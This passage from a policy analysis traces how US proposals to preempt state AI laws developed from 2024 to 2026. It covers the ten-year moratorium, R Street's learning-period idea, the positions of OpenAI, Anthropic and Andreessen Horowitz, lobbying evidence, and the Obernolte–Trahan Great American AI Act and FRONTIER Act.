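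Fortune (2025) noted that most leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration much of what OpenAI was now offering. The government would therefore have given up state oversight in exchange for cooperation it was already partly getting. OpenAI could answer that a voluntary promise to one president may not outlast his presidency, and that a permanent office with secure facilities would do the testing better.

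The size of the relief is also unclear. Lehane justified the trade by citing 781 pending state AI bills, but the operative clause covers only rules on frontier model security, which most of those bills did not address. The one example he gave was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before. On a strict reading, preemption would also apply only to companies that joined, so a developer that stayed out would still face every state's rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress, so the White House could support preemption but not grant it.

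### The ten-year question and Anthropic's dissent

Neither OpenAI's preemption proposal nor Google's filing amounted to a ten-year freeze on state laws. That helps explain Sam Altman's answer at the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) hearing on May 8. When Ted Cruz asked about a ten-year learning period and about federal preemption in general, Altman endorsed a single light-touch federal approach, which had been OpenAI's position in March. General preemption was the more familiar request for a developer to make.

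Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a New York Times essay in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing this fast. He warned that it would stop states from acting without providing a national policy as a backstop. Amodei wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks and what they do about the results. He accepted that such a federal standard could then supersede state laws.

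Anthropic and OpenAI were thus closer on preemption than the fight over the moratorium suggested. Both would accept one national rule for frontier models, but Anthropic wanted a binding rule in place before states lost their powers. Anthropic also had little to lose from a disclosure mandate, because it already published a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities.

### What the Action Plan did about state laws

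The White House released the plan in July 2025, a few weeks after the Senate had struck the moratorium. In it, the White House warned against burying such a new technology in bureaucracy, "whether at the state or Federal level", a passage the Cato Institute quoted. The companies had expressed a similar view in their submissions, but the plan's measures were weaker than what they had requested.

The administration's main measure was a pledge to make certain federal funding depend on a state's regulatory stance toward AI, according to Jones Day's *With New Action Plan, White House Launches AI Space Race* (2025). The administration also said in the plan that it did not want to interfere with prudent state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not specify which laws those were. A state with strict rules for AI developers might therefore lose a federal grant, but its attorney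 general could still enforce the rules against OpenAI or Google. Senate Republicans had tried a similar approach in June, when they tied the moratorium to broadband funds.

A second measure involved the Federal Communications Commission. Bullock, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, read the plan as suggesting that the commission might preempt some state AI rules under the Communications Act of 1934. He thought broad preemption under the act was unlikely to be lawful, because the commission's authority concerns telecommunications services, which most AI products are not. The companies had asked for a change in the law, but the president could use only funding and existing statutes.

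### What changed after the moratorium failed

After the moratorium failed and Congress left preemption out of the annual defense bill, Andreessen Horowitz published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* on December 17, 2025. The roadmap set out in more detail what the firm would accept from Congress. It came out the week after Trump's executive order on state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*. Four of its nine parts cover government use of AI and spending on talent, infrastructure and research. The other five cover harmful uses, children, national security, transparency and the division of power between Congress and the states.

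Perault had proposed most of that division in February. The roadmap lists children's safety and mental health among the areas where states could punish harmful uses of AI. States could also take the lead on insurance and education, and their courts would still hear injury claims. The firm wanted the federal statute to expressly guarantee these powers. This would leave states far more room to regulate insurance than the moratorium, which would probably have blocked a state rule aimed specifically at insurers' use of AI to review claims.

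The roadmap leaves a large category of state law, mandatory AI audits and impact assessments, in doubt. A state that requires employers to audit their hiring software is regulating how businesses use AI, so the rule seems to fall on the states' side of the line. But on the 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune and Perault dismissed audits and impact assessments as paperwork that burdens startups and does little to protect anyone. The firm clearly supports punishing an employer whose software discriminates, but it is less clear whether it would let a state require checks beforehand.

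The federal duties were the newer part. In March 2025 the firm had called reporting requirements a competitive threat to startups, and by December it was proposing some:

- **Children.** Those under 13 could not use AI services without a parent's consent. Where providers know that a user is between 13 and 17, they would have to offer parental controls and make clear that the system is not a human or a licensed professional. Providers would also need procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.
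- **Transparency.** Developers of base models, the general models on which others build products, would disclose who built the model, its release date and the period its training data covers. They would also list its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, its languages and its terms of service. Less powerful models would be exempt.
- **National security.** A federal office would test for capabilities such as helping with chemical or biological attacks or evading human control.

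The children's rules would impose substantial obligations on companies. The transparency rules would add much less, because most developers already publish nearly everything on the roadmap's list when they release a model. California's SB 53 also requires the largest frontier developers to report on safety, which the list omits. The government would carry out the national security testing, but the roadmap would not require developers to submit their models for it. If Congress adopted these parts as written and barred states from regulating development, the largest developers would lose more obligations under SB 53 than they gained under federal law.

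The firm's views had changed little further by the spring of 2026, after the White House sent Congress its legislative framework. On the podcast, Perault welcomed the framework because it contained few proposals aimed at model development. Both he and McCune opposed banning AI for everyone under 18. McCune also objected to plans to let the biggest AI laboratories write tests for a regulator to approve, since those laboratories could write tests that no startup could pass. This put the firm at odds with larger developers that wanted to work more closely with federal testers, as OpenAI had wanted in 2025.

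OpenAI's position changed more. In 2025 it asked for relief from state rules on frontier model security, but in 2026 it endorsed Illinois's bill and welcomed a common baseline among the states. Concern about a patchwork of state laws could explain the change, because the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois remove most of the patchwork for a frontier developer. But the change is harder to reconcile with the purely voluntary system OpenAI had proposed a year earlier. OpenAI may have preferred shaping the state rules to waiting for Congress, since the moratorium had been defeated and SB 53 was already in force.

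Agreement among three states on frontier models does not help companies that deploy AI, such as banks and ride-hailing companies, and these companies kept asking for federal action. In reply to a later White House request about regulatory reform, the American Bankers Association called for Congress to pass comprehensive laws on managing AI risk "with strong preemption of state requirements", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*.

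## How supporters reached the committee and what they changed

Companies, investors and think tanks asked for preemption before and after the House committee's decision in May 2025, but only the earlier requests could have shaped the moratorium. A claim that one of them did is more credible if the request matches the moratorium's text and the people who wrote the text acknowledge it. Among the 2025 requests, the R Street Institute's learning-period proposal has the strongest claim to influence. It came before the decision and partly resembles the moratorium, but the lawmakers behind the moratorium did not mention R Street when they explained it.

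### From a think-tank paper to the committee's files

Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a "learning period moratorium" on May 29, 2024, twelve days after Governor Polis signed the Colorado AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits him with proposing the idea first. His version would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, federal or state.

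A bipartisan House task force of 24 members, co-chaired by Obernolte, did not recommend a moratorium in its 273-page report on AI, published in December 2024. The report's chapter on preemption found benefits and drawbacks, recommended a study, and advised Congress to be precise about any state laws it displaced. This summary comes from Pallone's statement in the official hearing record, House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Pallone was arguing against the moratorium, but Obernolte, who defended it at the same hearing, did not claim that the report had recommended one.

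Thierer took the proposal to Energy and Commerce on April 3, 2025, about five weeks before the committee released its text. The committee's working group on data privacy had asked for comments, including on how state AI laws affected American leadership in AI. Thierer (2025) replied in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Congress should ideally preempt state barriers to AI outright. He doubted that members could agree on a federal framework, so he proposed a moratorium instead. He also quoted Perault's essay for Andreessen Horowitz on the burden for startups, which brought the venture firm's argument to the committee.

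| | R Street's filing, April 2025 | Committee's text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments bound | Federal, state and local | State and local |
| What stops | Creation of certain new AI rules | Enforcement of most AI-specific rules, new or existing |
| Subjects | Frontier models at a minimum, possibly also discrimination laws like Colorado's | AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems |
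| Length | Time-limited, with no number of years | Ten years |
| General laws | Still apply to AI | Still apply if they treat AI like comparable systems |

Both versions suspend rules written for AI and rely on general law in the meantime, but the committee did not simply copy R Street's filing. Thierer's version would have restrained federal agencies too, while the committee's left them free to write new AI rules. The committee's version was also harsher on the states, because it would have stopped them from enforcing laws they had already passed.

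Thierer said in an interview that he wrote none of the language, according to the extract in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. He praised the measure as "an ambitious approach". He could still have influenced the language, since a committee aide could have read his paper and written a different clause.

The ten-year term may have come from the Senate. Cruz had said he planned an AI proposal modeled on the internet tax moratorium, which Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) described as a ten-year measure, although the original act lasted three years. On May 8, three days before the House text appeared, he asked Sam Altman about a ten-year learning period. Thierer had promoted both the phrase "learning period" and the tax precedent for a year, so Cruz may have taken them from him. But Cruz could also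 have known the phrase from commercial spaceflight, where Congress used a learning period in a 2004 law that restricted federal safety rules.

### What the lawmakers said about its origin

Guthrie said that Obernolte was instrumental in drafting the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican*. At the May hearing, Obernolte repeated Guthrie's argument that state laws would interfere with the $500 million for federal AI, and said he was alarmed that legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in five months.

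Obernolte also wanted to avoid a repeat, with AI, of the committee's failure to pass a national privacy law. He said states that had written their own privacy laws felt "a creative ownership" over them and resisted a federal replacement. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, instead blamed technology companies, saying Republican leaders had killed the privacy bill as soon as Big Tech lobbied against it. Both accounts could be true, but by Obernolte's, the committee had a reason for the moratorium that did not depend on any request from industry.

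Guthrie and Obernolte also held the relevant views before R Street's April filing, in which Thierer quoted both men. By February 12, 2025, Obernolte had called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue" and described fifty sets of state rules as an enormous barrier to entry. Andreessen Horowitz had published Perault's essay eight days earlier, but the argument was too common for the timing to show that Obernolte borrowed it. In March Guthrie, the committee's chairman, warned against regulating as Europe or California does.

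These quotations show that Guthrie and Obernolte already believed the federal government should lead on AI. But a lawmaker can want federal AI rules without wanting to suspend state ones for a decade, so the quotations don't show where the moratorium came from. R Street had proposed a suspension before either man made these remarks.

In February 2026 Obernolte described the moratorium as "a messaging amendment", meant to start a conversation about which subjects belong to the states. He said at a telecommunications industry event that he had never expected it to get out of committee and was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026).

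Obernolte's account is hard to accept in full. Guthrie included the moratorium in the text he released for the committee's budget bill, and Republicans had the votes to pass that bill. In May 2025 Obernolte told Privacy Daily that his party had made a "pretty straightforward case" for the moratorium's connection to the budget. He would hardly have needed that argument if he expected the measure to die in committee. He gave his account in 2026, after a 99–1 defeat in the Senate, when he had good reason to make the original plan sound modest. Part of it does match what he said at the hearing, which was that he would prefer a halt of months and that ten years would motivate everyone to negotiate.

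### The hearing came after the vote

The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade heard four witnesses on May 21, 2025, a week after the full committee had approved the moratorium, so their testimony cannot have influenced that vote. The subcommittee had scheduled the hearing before the text came out, so Republicans did not arrange it to justify the vote.

Three of the witnesses wanted a national approach. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent most of his opening statement on European regulation and endorsed a moratorium when Obernolte asked him about it. Thierer supported it from the start. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, said that one federal framework would be better for startups than a patchwork. Obernolte counted him as a supporter "with some caveats", but Bhargava's opening statement did not mention the moratorium.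 He warned that a complete absence of guardrails could cause real harm and recommended audits and adversarial testing of models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute opposed the moratorium and argued that states had acted against AI scams and had addressed deepfakes well before Congress did.

When it voted, the committee had little evidence on the cost of conflicting state laws, as one exchange showed. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Heather for data on their fiscal effects. Heather offered an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the European Union's AI Act. Heather had no comparable figure for Colorado's law and said it was "very early days" for such estimates. Industry groups had evidently persuaded members that a patchwork of state laws was expensive, or members already believed it, though no one had measured the cost.

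Business groups also sent letters for the record. Organizations from seven states, including the Retail Association of Maine and the Nebraska chamber of commerce, wrote to their own states' delegations. The dated letters are from May 20 and 21. This pattern and timing suggest that someone organized the effort, but the published transcript lists the letters without their text, so it doesn't show whether they shared a template.

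Other industry statements from the period make the same argument in different words:

- CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, welcomed a pause on "inconsistent AI regulatory processes" in May.
- On May 20 West and Bernards (2025), who led the Consumer Technology Association's council of entrepreneurs, warned House Speaker Mike Johnson of "a labyrinth of state laws" and of ceding the future to China.
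- On June 27 U.S. Black Chambers (2025) and other business organizations told lawmakers that small firms had already suffered from "fragmented" rules on privacy and cybersecurity.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also sent a coalition letter to the Senate in June, with local chambers from Alabama to California among the signatories. None of these letters could have influenced the committee's text, because the groups wrote them in response to it. The groups were trying to preserve the moratorium on the House floor and in the Senate, where it failed.

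The hearing's most important statement for later legislation came from Trahan, who opposed the moratorium. She called it a giveaway to Big Tech and complained that the technology industry had been "wildly successful in shaping the discourse around regulation" in Congress. But she agreed with the moratorium's supporters that differing state laws were bad for companies, consumers and innovation. A year later, she was writing a preemption bill with Obernolte.

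### What lobbying and campaign money can show

Federal disclosures show that technology companies were spending more on lobbying before the committee acted. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. A company that lobbies Congress must report each quarter how much it spent on lobbying, which issues it raised, and whether it contacted the House, the Senate or a federal agency. It does not have to name the members it met, state its position or say how much it spent on each issue. OpenAI's figure therefore covers all its federal lobbying and does not show how much, if any, went toward preemption.

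The dates are also a problem because the report for April to June 2025 combines the weeks before the committee's vote, the vote itself and the Senate fight that followed into one total. Disclosure law also generally exempts testimony at a committee's hearings and written answers to its requests for comments. R Street's filing is the clearest documented route from a supporter to the committee, but a lobbying report does not have to include that kind of contact.

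Leading the Future, the political group that Andreessen Horowitz helped fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. That was three months after the committee's vote and almost two months after the Senate struck the moratorium, so the group's spending cannot have caused the vote. Lawmakers could have acted in the hope of future support, but a later donation alone is no evidence that they did. The $100 million was committed, not necessarily received or spent. The group's reports to the Federal Election Commission are a better measure because they list contributions and spending by date.

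By 2026, members were writing new bills while the group was active in their elections, so the timing no longer ruled out its influence on the text. A match between the new bills and the donors' wishes would therefore be stronger evidence of influence than it was in 2025.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. The draft was 269 pages long and had six sponsors, three from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte, Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Erin Houchin of Indiana were the four sponsors who sat on Energy and Commerce.

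The draft bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to the text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have enforced laws on what happens after a developer deploys a model. California probably could not have enforced SB 53, its frontier-model law, during those three years, but Oregon could still have let people sue a chatbot company.

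This is close to the division between building and using AI that Perault had proposed in February 2025. His proposal came first, and the text matches it much more closely than the moratorium matched R Street's filing. But the Carnegie Endowment's researchers had also identified model development as the area best suited to federal rules, and the White House had asked Congress in March to preempt burdensome state laws. Obernolte himself had spoken in February of giving the federal government and the states separate "lanes". So many people had supported the idea by then that the text alone can't show who persuaded the sponsors.

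The rest of the draft was further from what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have forced the most powerful frontier laboratories to open up their models. It also included audit duties, and Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff had dismissed audits as paperwork. OpenAI's 2025 proposal had been voluntary. The draft combined binding federal duties with preemption, which was closer to what Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed when he opposed the moratorium.

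Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". This opponent's description is weak evidence of the companies' views, since the draft gave them both relief and new obligations.

Opposition from the states is better documented. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Lawmakers in Trahan's state warned her that the bill could gut consumer protections such as privacy laws. Under the draft's wording, a privacy law that applied to a finished product would have survived, but a rule on what personal data a developer may use for training might not have. By June 9, Trahan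 had already told reporters she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. The largest must publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits, and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

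The sponsors revised the June draft over seven weeks of feedback and narrowed its preemption of state law, according to a congressional statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, had been concerned about the first draft. In another statement on Capitol Releases, Purser praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" and called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

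The evidence that critics of broad preemption changed the July bill is therefore stronger than the evidence that R Street shaped the moratorium. The critics objected before the sponsors rewrote the text, the new text was closer to their position, and the sponsors attributed the changes to "stakeholder feedback." But that feedback could have included comments from companies, and the state legislators had asked for no preemption at all.

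Frontier developers also kept much of what they had wanted. According to a release on Capitol Releases, the bill still set one national standard for transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risks. Those are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A developer such as OpenAI would have had one set of rules to follow, though a binding one.

On November 19, Trahan proposed a revision that would set a federal minimum and preserve stronger state laws. A state such as Illinois could keep an audit requirement that went beyond the federal minimum. Developers could therefore still face extra duties in some states, which supporters of preemption had been trying to prevent since early 2025.

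The revision came about two weeks after Democrats won control of the House starting in January 2027. Any bill Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it before a committee with a Democratic majority. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won, their party's own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main vehicle for federal legislation.
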